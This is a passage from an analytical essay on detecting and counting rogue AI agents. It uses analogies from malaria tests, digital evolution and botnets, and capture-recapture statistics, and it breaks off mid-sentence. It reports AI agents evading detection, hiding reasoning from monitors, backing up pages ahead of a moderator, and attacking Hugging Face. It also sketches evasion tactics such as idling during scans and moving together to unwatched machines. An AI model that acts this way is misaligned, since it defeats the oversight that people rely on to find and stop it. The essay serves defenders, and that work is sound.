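Feleke and colleagues also looked for traces of recent selection in the parasites' DNA. When a mutation spreads quickly, sexual reproduction has little time to shuffle the DNA around it, so its carriers share long matching stretches. Parasites without hrp2 had almost identical DNA along the 28,000 letters they analysed next to the deletion, while in parasites that still had the gene, the similarity broke down within a short distance. They infer that the deletion arose once in the parasites they sampled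 and spread recently under strong selection. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection*, a small later study in the Ethiopian town of Mizan Aman, reports that the rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections.

Testing cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Peru, parasites without hrp2 became more common while clinics diagnosed malaria mainly by microscope. In Ethiopia, some parasites had lost the gene by 2009, before HRP2 tests were in wide use and could have favoured them. Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*, analysed 74 samples from that year. Two lacked both hrp2 and a related gene, hrp3, and another 21 lacked only hrp3.

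The related gene, hrp3, matters because many HRP2 tests also react to the protein it makes. A parasite that had already lost hrp3 needed only one more deletion for these tests to miss it. Feleke and colleagues propose that the loss of hrp3 spread first, for reasons nobody yet understands, and that testing then favoured parasites that lost hrp2 as well. Rogue agents might become harder to find in a similar way. For example, an agent could run a small model because it is cheap, and so already lack the heavy GPU use that one detector is designed to pick up.

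Losing the hrp2 gene seems to make malaria parasites spread slightly less. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, fitted a model of malaria transmission to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia. They estimated that parasites without the gene contribute 96.4% as much to new infections each day as ordinary ones do. An infection would have to last about 4% longer to make up for this, and one that escapes treatment can easily last that much longer.

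If the trait that hides parasites from a test also makes them less fit, they should become less common once the test is withdrawn. Eritrea withdrew HRP2 tests in 2016. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that 9.4% of 715 infections in 2019 lacked hrp2. That is far below the 62% found in 2016, but the two hospitals from the earlier survey supplied no samples in 2019. In the zone of Gash Barka, which has an earlier figure, the share fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4% in 2019. Mihreteab and colleagues think the decline may be real but warn that differences in sampling and laboratory methods could also explain it.

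Watson and colleagues also found that selection for the deletion is stronger where malaria is rarer, especially when fewer than 20% of young children carry visible parasites. One likely reason is that people in high-malaria areas often carry several strains at once. An ordinary strain then triggers the test, and the treatment also kills the strain with the deletion. Similarly, an owner who wipes a machine because of one conspicuous agent could unknowingly delete an inconspicuous one too. As suppression shrinks the population, fewer agents share a machine, so hiding protects them better.

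Chance also matters more in small populations. In the model, hidden strains can die out by bad luck in places with very little malaria, even though conditions favour them. According to the World Health Organization's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*, more than 40 countries have reported the deletions, but they have become common enough to require a different test only in parts of South America and the Horn of Africa. So a widely used test can help the parasites it misses to spread, but in most countries they have not yet become dominant.

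### Digital organisms that played dead

In Sweden and the Horn of Africa, chance mutations had made some organisms undetectable by tests that nobody had designed with them in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, is a fact-checked collection of anecdotes from researchers who let programs evolve on computers. In one case, digital organisms evolved to behave differently during a test.

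Charles Ofria worked with small self-copying programs that mutate and compete for computing time. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the population levelled off for a while, then began to rise again.

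This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants had stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly once they were back in the population. Ofria changed the test to supply the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Programs that used their speed advantage only some of the time then spread. A program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

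These programs were far too simple to understand that someone was testing them. Random mutation and repeated deletion were enough to produce behaviour that looks like deceit. But this process needs many mutations and generations, and AI agents that copy their weights exactly would produce few mutations. The longest line of descent in Guan and colleagues' week-long worm trials was seven generations. Rogue agents would probably take a long time to evolve concealment through this process alone.

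### Learning within a single run

Unlike parasites, AI agents can also become harder to find by learning from their losses, which is faster. Suppose an agent loses three machines, works out that each had run a security scan at night, and from then on stays idle at night. It has become harder to find without reproducing. This could happen even in a population where every agent started out equally conspicuous, so refuting the four premises would not rule it out.

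*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalising visible signs of unwanted reasoning can teach a model to hide the signs while it keeps the reasoning. This gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that removing agents makes the survivors harder to find, but the comparison is loose. In training, a developer adjusts the same model after each penalty. A deleted agent learns nothing, and other agents could learn from the deletion only if they noticed it.

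An agent can also pass on what it learns. If it writes "stay idle at night" in its memory file and copies the file when it copies itself, the new agents start with that lesson. A defender could find out where the habit comes from by restarting captured agents on an isolated network with their memory erased. If they still stay idle at night, the habit comes from their weights or instructions. If they don't, they had learned it during the run or copied it from an agent that had.

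Timing can also help show whether agents have changed their behaviour. Selective removal can lower average detectability only as fast as defenders remove conspicuous agents. If average detectability halved in a week when defenders removed almost no agents, and the search and the agents' locations stayed the same, the remaining agents would almost certainly have changed their behaviour.

### Defenders also learn

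The four premises don't account for defenders improving their detectors, which happened in both medical cases. Abbott and Roche redesigned their chlamydia tests in 2008 to look for two pieces of DNA instead of one, so that losing one piece no longer hides the bacterium. In April 2026, WHO approved three new rapid malaria tests for international purchasing (WHO, 2026). They detect a different protein that the parasite cannot easily do without.

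WHO now recommends that countries switch to such tests when hrp2 deletions cause more than 5% of cases to go undetected. According to slides from MESA (2025), a malaria research network, WHO chose 5% because around that level the HRP2 test may miss more cases through deletions than an alternative would miss through its lower sensitivity. An agency choosing between detectors for rogue agents faces the same trade-off. A detector known to miss one kind of agent may still find more agents overall than its replacement, until that kind makes up enough of the population.

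Researchers are also getting better at exposing concealed behaviour in AI models. In an idealised setting, the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* could distinguish models with a hidden behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, from models without one. The method involves training the model further, so a defender would first need a copy of its weights. Defenders usually have to catch a rogue agent to get its weights, and the agents they catch are disproportionately conspicuous.

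In both medical cases, it took a long time to discover that the routine test was missing infections. In Sweden, the share of positive tests was falling in early 2005, but nobody reported the variant until late 2006. Eritrea had used rapid tests for eight years before failures were reported in 2014, and it took two more years to withdraw the tests. In each country, a second method confirmed the problem by detecting infections that the routine test had missed.

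## When activity disappears from one place

The chlamydia and malaria tests missed infections in patients whom doctors did test. A defender can also miss agents because they have left the place it watches. Suppose the agency has been finding 200 agents a month on one company's cloud servers, and this month it finds none. The agents may have stopped running (cessation), be hiding from the detector on the same servers (concealment), or have moved to machines the agency doesn't search (displacement).

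The agency can test for concealment by searching the same servers with a second method, as Ripa and Nilsson did for chlamydia. That search won't find displaced agents, however good the method is, because they have left those servers. Unless someone has a record of shutting the agents down, the agency can only infer cessation from failing to find them anywhere else.

Finding agents elsewhere doesn't prove displacement either. If the agency starts searching a second company's servers after the drop and finds 150 agents, they may have arrived last week or have been there for a year. To tell which, the agency needs older records from the second company, or a feature that identifies these agents as the ones that disappeared.

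### The wiki that went quiet

In the spring of 2026, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's began writing on public websites, mainly on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues. The agents started posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and removed it. Activity jumped on 16 June, and over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, many of them sharing answers to timed research tasks. The edits stopped on 22 June. The investigators found about 18,000 posts on public sites in all.

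*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity went undetected until late August. The moderator had seen spam but had not recognised who was producing it. So the investigators reconstructed the rise and fall of the activity afterwards from the wiki's edit history.

Visits from internet addresses belonging to OpenAI staff began on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that the agents were its own. Willison presumes that the company shut them down, which is the most likely explanation. But the edit history would look the same if the research task had simply ended, or if OpenAI had cut off the agents' access to the wiki and left them running.

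The disappearance of activity would also look the same if the agents had moved to another site, and these agents did respond to removal. On 19 June, some noticed that a moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies that the moderator would reach last.

The best evidence against the agents having moved to another site comes from urlquery.net, a service that opens web links and publishes a record of each scan. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes about 30,000 scans that agents may have requested. Many were attempts to get data from sources that the wiki agents also sought data from, and both the scans and the wiki edits fell sharply on the same day. If the agents had switched from the wiki to urlquery, the number of scans should have risen. The simultaneous fall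 suggests that something happened to the agents or to their internet access.

This rules out a move to only one other site, and neither site stayed completely quiet. DSEWiki had a last burst of edits, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July, and Cable and colleagues found similar scans as late as 16 September. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Someone who watched only DSEWiki until the end of June would have been nearly right to conclude that activity had ended there, but wrong to conclude that it had ended everywhere.

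### The attack that the wiki gave no warning of

On 27 June, five days after the wiki edits stopped, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation could continue. An internal team had seen an agent using that board about a month earlier.

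The following events are allegations from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state says that agents regained internet access by 9 July, and that about 700 of them then took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 9 and 16 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

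The wiki's investigators think the agents on Hugging Face were a different group from the wiki agents. The wiki agents were looking up statistics on subjects such as health and wages, while the other group was looking for security flaws, which OpenAI had taken to be part of a test of that group's capabilities. If the investigators are right, no agent moved from the wiki to Hugging Face, so this was not displacement. The silence on the wiki was good evidence about the agents that had been writing there, but it gave no information about any others.

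An agency that treated "OpenAI agents acting outside their limits" as a single population would have made the same mistake as if the agents had moved. It would have seen activity drop to almost nothing in late June, two or three weeks before the most serious attack of the summer. An agency can trace agents that have moved by their names, habits or accounts, but to find a separate group, it has to search places that the first group gave it no reason to suspect.

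Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that the same agents were in two places. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to post. Cable and colleagues say their data are consistent with agents learning such habits over one or more training runs, but don't prove it. If agents do learn this way, new ones could resume the activity after OpenAI had shut down every earlier one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* proposes instead that each agent searched for suitable sites and this wiki came up early. The investigators got a similar suggestion when they asked another company's model for candidate sites. Agents that have never been in contact may therefore turn up at the same sites.

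### What later searches added

The investigators published their findings on 4 September, and other people began looking within hours. According to Axios, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. He belongs to the volunteer group that has found likely activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and the volunteers haven't traced most of the new sites to any company.

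Searching for known names and phrases is efficient, but it finds only agents that write like the ones already caught. It would miss an agent that used an ordinary name or only read pages. The number of sites found this way is therefore a minimum.

Cable and colleagues searched scan records instead of posts. They found agents making complex use of urlquery from 6 March, about two months before the earliest previously reported activity, and weaker signs from November 2025. A week later, the same team published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which added records from a Portuguese web archive. These showed more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June alone. They also included 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, which the team does not confidently attribute to OpenAI.

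Investigators at Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had also probed the websites of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, among others. Some of the records the investigators needed were gone or inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

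The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own systems only after reading such reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* reports that the foundation found test edits and millions of automated requests from OpenAI agents, but no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia published its explanation on 5 October.

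These delays distort charts of the activity over time. The first public report came about 15 weeks after the first posts on the German wiki and about 29 weeks after the first complex use of urlquery. A chart by date of discovery would show a sharp rise in rogue activity in September and October, although the largest bursts on record happened in June. A chart by date of activity understates recent activity, because searchers have had less time to find it. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and searchers find 20% of them within a month, 50% within three months and 80% within six. The chart will show 80 incidents for six months ago, 50 for three months ago and 20 for last month. Whenever it is drawn, it will appear to show a steep decline over the previous six months.

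The known total is likely to keep rising for the same reason. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised agent activity, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it had said could take months. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than outside researchers had discovered. Infobae reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these cases public. If both figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. The 80 also includes only incidents that OpenAI had noticed.

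This evidence is only indirectly relevant to suppression. OpenAI had started these agents for training or testing and could end their runs, so most of them don't meet the strict definition of a rogue agent, even though nobody had authorised what they did. Nothing published about them shows that they replaced lost agents by copying themselves. New agents appeared because OpenAI started new runs. A fall in activity could therefore reflect the company's schedule, and may have done so in late September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models. Infobae reports California's claim that the pause lasted five days. The wiki case does show how much activity at one site can mislead an observer about activity elsewhere, whether or not the agents copy themselves.

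### Browser mining after Coinhive closed

Criminals who hijack computers for profit offer a cleaner test, because one of their main suppliers closed on a known date. Computers mine cryptocurrency by doing heavy calculation in return for coins. From 2017, many websites made visitors' browsers do this without asking, mostly with code from a company called Coinhive. *Truth in Web Mining* (2018) found that Coinhive accounted for 69% of the browser miners in its data. Coinhive shut down on 8 March 2019.

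Later that year, in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) rechecked 2,770 websites that a detector had caught mining before the closure. The same detector found only 24 (0.9%) still mining. The researchers also checked 500 of the sites by hand and found six (1.2%) still mining. The two rates are close, so concealment explains little of the fall on these sites.

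The old list could not include sites that had started mining after it was made. The 24 sites on it that were still mining ran eight different scripts. When the researchers searched the web for those scripts, they found them on 632 websites, 26 times as many as they had found by revisiting the old list. Even this search could find only sites that shared a script with one of the 24, much as the volunteers could find only agents that wrote like those on the wiki.

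The 632 sites don't measure displacement, however, because Varlioglu and colleagues had no earlier count for the eight scripts. Some of these sites may have been using them all along. More than 30,000 websites contained Coinhive's code in November 2017 and some 7,000 did in September 2019, so about 23,000 had dropped it. Even if all 632 sites had switched from Coinhive, they would make up for less than 3% of that loss. Many of the 7,000 probably weren't mining either. Of the 500 sites checked by hand, 58 still contained code that was trying to reach Coinhive's dead servers.

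Varlioglu and colleagues conclude that browser mining continued but had become less attractive. The currency that Coinhive mined had lost up to 85% of its value in the year before the closure, and most websites could earn more from advertising, so miners had less reason to move. Rogue agents would still need computing power after losing one source of it, so they might look for another more quickly. Some miners may have needed more time to move. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025) describes the drop as lasting until criminals shifted to other mining services. A search of websites would also miss anyone who had moved to malware installed directly on computers.

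### When observatories disagree

A displaced attacker can disappear from a detector's records by changing method instead of location, if each detector picks up only certain methods. This happens with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic.

In a direct-path attack, the attacker's machines send traffic straight to the target. In a reflection attack, they send requests to other servers in the target's name, and the servers' larger replies flood the target. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues compared ten data sets on these attacks from 2019 to 2023 in *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024). Some of the data came from honeypots, decoy machines that pose as vulnerable servers, which record reflection attacks but miss direct-path ones. Other data came from network telescopes, which collect traffic sent to unused internet addresses. They detect certain direct-path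 attacks but generally miss reflection attacks. Companies that monitor traffic on its way to the target can see both kinds, but only on their own networks.

If attackers switched from reflection to direct-path attacks, the honeypots would record a decline and the telescopes an increase. Something like this may have happened. The security company Netscout reported 17% fewer reflection attacks worldwide in 2022 than in 2021 and credited a campaign against the forged addresses they rely on. Reflection attacks also fell over that period, by varying amounts, in the data sets that Hiesgen and colleagues examined. But four of the five observatories able to see direct-path attacks recorded an increase over the four years, which someone with only a honeypot would have missed. Vetrivel, Noroozian and colleagues (2023) also describe networks of hijacked household devices as challenging the popularity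 of older reflection techniques.

Two opposite trends would appear whether the same attackers switched or some attackers gave up while others started. To tell which happened, researchers would have to follow individual attackers or the services that sell attacks. Hiesgen and colleagues note that these services often return under new web addresses within a few months of a police takedown, and found no lasting decline in reflection attacks after recent large takedowns.

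Commercial reports don't resolve the disagreement. Hiesgen and colleagues reviewed 24 of them, mostly about 2022. Five described a rise in direct-path attacks and none described a fall. For reflection attacks, two described a rise and three a fall. The companies sell protection against such attacks, and Hiesgen and colleagues complain that some choose their numbers to make the threat appear to be growing. Even without that incentive, observatories that used the same kind of instrument could reach different results, because they watched different parts of the internet or set different thresholds for what counts as an attack. A steady count on a second channel is therefore weaker evidence when nobody knows how much of the activity that channel captures.

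### What watching the alternatives is worth

An agency can work out roughly how much a quiet alternative should reassure it. Return to the 200 agents that vanished from one company's servers, and suppose that they either stopped or moved. Let c be the probability that a moving agent goes to a place the agency already watches, and p the probability that the agency finds it there within a month. If the agents choose their destinations independently, the probability that all 200 moved without the agency finding a single one is

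(1 − c × p)²⁰⁰

If the agents all move together, the agency will almost certainly find some of them if it watches their destination and none if it doesn't, so the probability of finding none is about 1 − c. The table assumes that p is 10% and that, before looking, the agency thought the agents were as likely to have moved as to have stopped.

| Chance that a destination is watched (c) | How the agents move | Chance of finding none if they moved | Chance that they moved, given that none turned up |
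|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Independently | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | Independently | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | All to one place | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | All to one place | 10% | 9% |

If the agency watches 2% of likely destinations, finding nothing barely changes its opinion. If it watches 50%, it would almost certainly detect agents that choose their destinations independently, but a group that moves together would have an even chance of escaping notice. The wiki agents shared links and advice about where to get data, so a defender should not assume that such agents choose independently.

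The hardest number to estimate is c, because it depends on where these particular agents would go, which may have little to do with how much of the internet the agency watches. Agents fleeing removal may well avoid places where defenders are active, which would make c smaller than the agency's coverage suggests. If the agency had covered nine out of ten cloud companies but the agents had moved to privately owned machines, c would have been zero. The DDoS data suggest that covering different methods can matter as much as covering different places. Once several channels are running, capture-recapture methods can get further information from the agents that more than one channel detects.

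A fall in activity in one place is stronger evidence of suppression if defenders were already monitoring the other places and methods the agents could have switched to. Monitoring that starts after the fall has no baseline for comparison. If the agency begins monitoring a second company in July and finds 30 agents, it can't tell whether they arrived in June or were already there. If it finds none, the new detector may not work there.

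Researchers can check later whether activity fell, even if nobody was reading the records at the time, as long as someone kept them. No outsider is known to have been watching urlquery for agents in June, but three months later Cable and colleagues used its dated scans to show that activity there had fallen along with the wiki's. Where Ali Majid and colleagues found that the records were gone, nobody can make that comparison from public data.

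## Capture-recapture: what overlap between detectors shows

A channel is a source of detections with its own method, such as a network of honeypots or a cloud provider's abuse reports. An agency that searches for rogue agents through two channels at once can learn something about the agents both missed by checking which agents both found.

Suppose the agency's search finds six agents in June and a second channel finds ten, including three of those six. If the second channel's ten are typical, the agency's search finds about 30% of all agents, so about 20 exist.

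In general, let the first channel find n₁ agents and the second n₂, with m agents on both lists. If the channels are independent, so that appearing on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of appearing on the other, the first channel should find about the same share of the second channel's agents as of all agents:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Biologists obtain it by marking animals, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a later catch, which is why the method is called capture-recapture. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. The method is useful to the agency mainly because m / n₂ estimates the first channel's detectability, which the agency can't get from a count alone.

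The estimate is fragile when the overlap is small. If only one agent had been on both lists, the answer would have been 60 instead of 20, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero. Khan, Lee and Dombrowski (2017), in *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity*, give the usual remedy for an empty overlap, Chapman's correction:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For lists of six and ten agents with no overlap, this formula gives 76, the most it can give for lists of those lengths. But if 600 agents existed, two such lists would have no agent in common about nine times in ten. An estimate of 76 would therefore mostly reflect how short the lists were.

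### Agents that copy themselves or change identity

The formula assumes a closed population, which neither gains nor loses members between the two channels' observations. If agents only make copies in that interval, the formula estimates the number of agents at the second observation. If agents only disappear, and do so at random, it estimates the number at the first. If both happen, the estimate is too high for either date, because agents that disappeared cannot be on the second list and new copies could not have been on the first.

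Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, so two channels that observe a week apart could detect largely different agents. Removing agents also reduces the overlap. Biologists put marked fish back in the water, but if an agency deletes each agent as soon as the first channel detects it, the second channel can't detect it, so the overlap will be close to zero and the estimate enormous. To use the method, the agency would have to let both channels record for a short period before removing anything, and accept whatever harm the agents do in the meantime.

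The agency must also recognise when two records refer to the same agent. If an agent has changed its name or address between the channels, the agency misses a match and overestimates the population. False matches lead it to underestimate the population. In Khan and colleagues' method for counting hidden groups of people, participants identify acquaintances by coded phone numbers, which show only whether each digit is odd or even and low or high. This protects anonymity, but different people can share a code, so the researchers have to estimate how many matches are false.

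Copies make false matches especially likely. A model's weights are a poor identifier, because every copy of Qwen3.6-27B has the same ones, including the copies that people run lawfully. A copy becomes a separate agent once it is running, so the agency needs something that distinguishes it from its original. If the agents keep memory files, the latest entries would work well. Two copies share every entry up to the moment of copying and then diverge, so only a match on the latest entries suggests a single agent. These entries would also stay with an agent that moved to another machine. However, an abuse report is unlikely to include an agent's memory.

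Agents that merge or share hardware cause a different error. If small devices rely on one captured GPU machine, as in Guan and colleagues' experiment, one channel might list the devices and the other the GPU machine. The lists would then not overlap, even though both channels had found the same system.

When individuals are hard to match across lists, investigators can count larger units. *Fishing for phishes* (2007), by Weaver and Collins, applies capture-recapture to two major lists of reported phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Phishers take over other people's machines and vary their web addresses to get past filters, so matching individual addresses would miss many repeats. Weaver and Collins instead counted blocks of internet addresses and grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into "scams". An agency could similarly group AI agents into families that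 share credentials or instructions. This would make matching easier, but the number of families can fall while the surviving families grow.

Researchers who measure botnets, networks of hijacked computers, have also argued over what to count. In *My Botnet Is Bigger Than Yours (Maybe, Better Than Yours)* (2007), Moheeb Abu Rajab and colleagues showed that different definitions of size gave widely different figures for the same botnets. The number of computers ever infected can be far larger than the number online at one time. Cloned bots and temporary moves between botnets made the counts harder to interpret. The gap between total and simultaneous counts could be even larger for rogue agents. If 1,000 agents are running at any time and each lasts one day before a copy replaces it, about 30,000 different agents exist over a month. An agency that compares monthly lists should specify which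 number it wants.

### Channels that affect each other

Independence can fail because one channel changes what the other finds. An agent that notices the first channel probing it may move or go quiet before the second channel can detect it. Ecologists call animals that avoid traps after being caught once "trap-shy". This avoidance shrinks the overlap, so the agency would overestimate the number of agents.

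Shared intelligence feeds are probably the more common problem, because security organisations routinely exchange lists of suspicious addresses. If the second channel checks every address that the first one publishes, their lists will overlap heavily however many agents both have missed. The agency would mistake this overlap for independent confirmation and underestimate the population. It should use only the agents that each channel found before receiving the other's data, which requires both channels to record how they found each agent.

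The following table shows the size of these errors when 1,000 agents exist and each channel would normally find 10% of them.

| What happens | First list | Second list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Copies replace half of the agents between observations | 100 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 |
| The agency misses half of the true matches | 100 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 |
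| The agency matches agents by a code with only 256 values | 100 | 100 | 39 | About 260 |
| Half of the agents on the first list avoid the second channel | 100 | 95 | 5 | 1,900 |
| A shared feed leads the second channel to half of the first list's agents that it would have missed | 100 | 145 | 55 | 264 |

A change in any of these conditions could look like a change in the population. If the two channels began sharing a feed in March, that month's estimate would drop by about three-quarters even if no agents had been removed.

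### Agents that both channels tend to miss

The remaining assumption is equal detectability, which only one channel has to satisfy. If one channel finds every agent with the same probability, its list is a representative sample of the population, and it doesn't matter which agents the other channel tends to find. Khan and colleagues doubt that official records often meet this condition for hidden human populations, since arrests and hospital admissions seldom sample them at random. The estimate is biased when the agents that are hard for one channel to find are also hard for the other.

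The earlier example with two types of agent shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose a second channel finds 50% of conspicuous agents and 2% of inconspicuous ones each month, the same rates as the agency's own search, and the two are independent within each type. The second channel records agents before the agency removes any, and the agency removes only those its own search found, so the population follows the same course as before.

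| Month | Expected count in each channel | Expected overlap | All agents | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 452 | 225 | 1,000 | 908 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 20.6 | 217 | 93 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 182 | 39 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 190 | 28 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 230 | 67 |

The month 1 estimate is only 9% too low, but the standard formula for chance error would make it look more certain than it is. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 850 to 970, which excludes the true figure of 1,000. It accounts for chance variation in how many agents land on both lists, but not for agents that both channels tend to miss. By month 7 the estimate is about a fifth of the true number.

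The removal method, which biologists use in trout streams, also gave 908 for month 1. This is no coincidence. If p is each agent's detectability, both methods produce, on average, roughly

(sum of p)² / (sum of p²)

If p is an agent's chance of being detected in one pass or by one channel, the sum of p² over all agents is both the expected drop in catch from the first pass to the second in the removal method and the expected overlap between two identical channels in capture-recapture. A conspicuous agent (p = 0.5) adds 0.25 to this sum and an inconspicuous one (p = 0.02) adds only 0.0004, so a handful of conspicuous agents can dominate it. A second channel with the same blind spot as the first therefore corrects no more than repeated searching with the first would.

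The estimate does have one advantage over the count, because it starts to rise sooner. The population begins to grow in month 7, and the estimate stops falling in month 9 and the count in month 12. The estimate turns sooner because the overlap shrinks faster than the lists do as inconspicuous agents come to make up most of each list.

By then, however, the agency's two lists barely overlap. In month 12, there is about a two-in-three chance that no agent is on both. With five agents on each list, Chapman's correction gives an estimate of 35 if the lists share no agents and 17 if they share one. Both figures are far below 230, and a single detection would be enough to halve the estimate.

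Pooling several months can at least show whether the overlap between the channels has changed. In month 1, each channel finds half of the agents on the other's list. Over months 10 to 12 together, each channel finds about 17 agents, and about two of them are found by both. If the share were still half, there would be eight or nine, and chance would produce two or fewer only about once in a thousand times. The agency could be confident that the share had fallen and that the falling count was no longer a reliable guide to the population, even though it could not say how many agents were left.

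### Why the estimate is often a lower bound

Anne Chao, a statistician, found a way to use overlap without assuming that agents are alike. Suppose there are T channels, and each agent has its own detectability p, which is the same in every channel. Let f₁ be the number of agents that exactly one channel found, f₂ the number that exactly two found, and f₀ the unknown number that none found. Then, apart from chance,

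f₀ ≥ (T − 1) / T × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The bound follows from the odds that a channel misses an agent, (1 − p) / p. The ratio f₀ / f₁ equals the average of these odds among agents found once, divided by T. The ratio f₁ / f₂ equals their average among agents found twice, multiplied by 2 / (T − 1). Agents found once are, on average, at least as hard to find as agents found twice, so the first average is at least as large as the second. Writing this inequality in terms of the two ratios and rearranging gives the bound.

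With two channels and lists of equal length, adding this minimum to the number of agents found gives n₁ × n₂ / m. The 39 agents in month 7 are therefore best read as "at least 39, and possibly many more". *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) reaches a related conclusion for models that don't specify the spread of detectability. Their estimates of the undetected share settle on the sharpest lower bound that can be estimated.

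A lower bound can show that the agency should keep searching, but not that it can stop. If the bound is 400, many agents remain and the search should continue. If it is 28, there may be 28 agents or 2,800. To stop, the agency needs an upper limit, which overlap can't provide without further assumptions. The lower bound can also be too high if agents avoid a second detection or the agency misses matches, since both push the estimate up.

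### Choosing a second channel

A second channel is most useful if it misses different agents from the first. If it found 10% of each type, the formula would give the true population in every month of the example, apart from random error. The overlap would still be tiny late in the year, at about 0.5 agents in month 12, so the agency's estimate would be correct on average but vary widely.

The formula overestimates the population when the two channels have opposite strengths. A second channel that found 2% of conspicuous agents and 50% of inconspicuous ones would produce a month 1 estimate of 3,074, three times the true number. That channel would still help the agency find and remove agents that the first one misses, but the agency shouldn't use the two lists in the Lincoln-Petersen formula.

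Adding more sensors of one kind doesn't solve the problem. From July 2014, Thomas, Clayton and Beresford ran a network of about 65 honeypots to record reflection attacks. Their paper, *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, uses capture-recapture to estimate that the network observed between 85.1% and 96.6% of such attacks. Other researchers later compared the victims recorded by a large honeypot network with those that a DDoS protection company had confirmed. Only 3% of all the victims were in both sets, which means that the honeypots had recorded about 6% of the company's victims.

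That comparison used different data, so it doesn't directly refute the earlier figure. But an attacker who recognises and avoids honeypots won't appear in any honeypot's records. Those records could then overlap almost completely while missing most attacks, and only a different kind of detection channel would reveal the gap.

### Three or more channels

With two channels, the agency can't tell from the lists alone whether the channels are independent. A third channel allows a partial check. Three channels, A, B and C, sort the detected agents into seven groups: found by A only, by A and B only, by all three, and so on. The agents that no channel found form an eighth group.

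A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms. One term sets the general level, one for each channel reflects how many agents it finds, and one for each pair of channels reflects how much being found by one changes an agent's odds of being found by the other. The term for A and B would be positive if they shared a feed and negative if agents avoided B after meeting A. The sizes of the seven groups are enough to estimate these terms.

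It cannot estimate a further term for all three channels together, because that would require the size of the eighth group. Analysts therefore set this term to zero. They assume that the association between A and B is the same among agents that C found as among agents that C missed. This leads to a formula for the agents nobody found:

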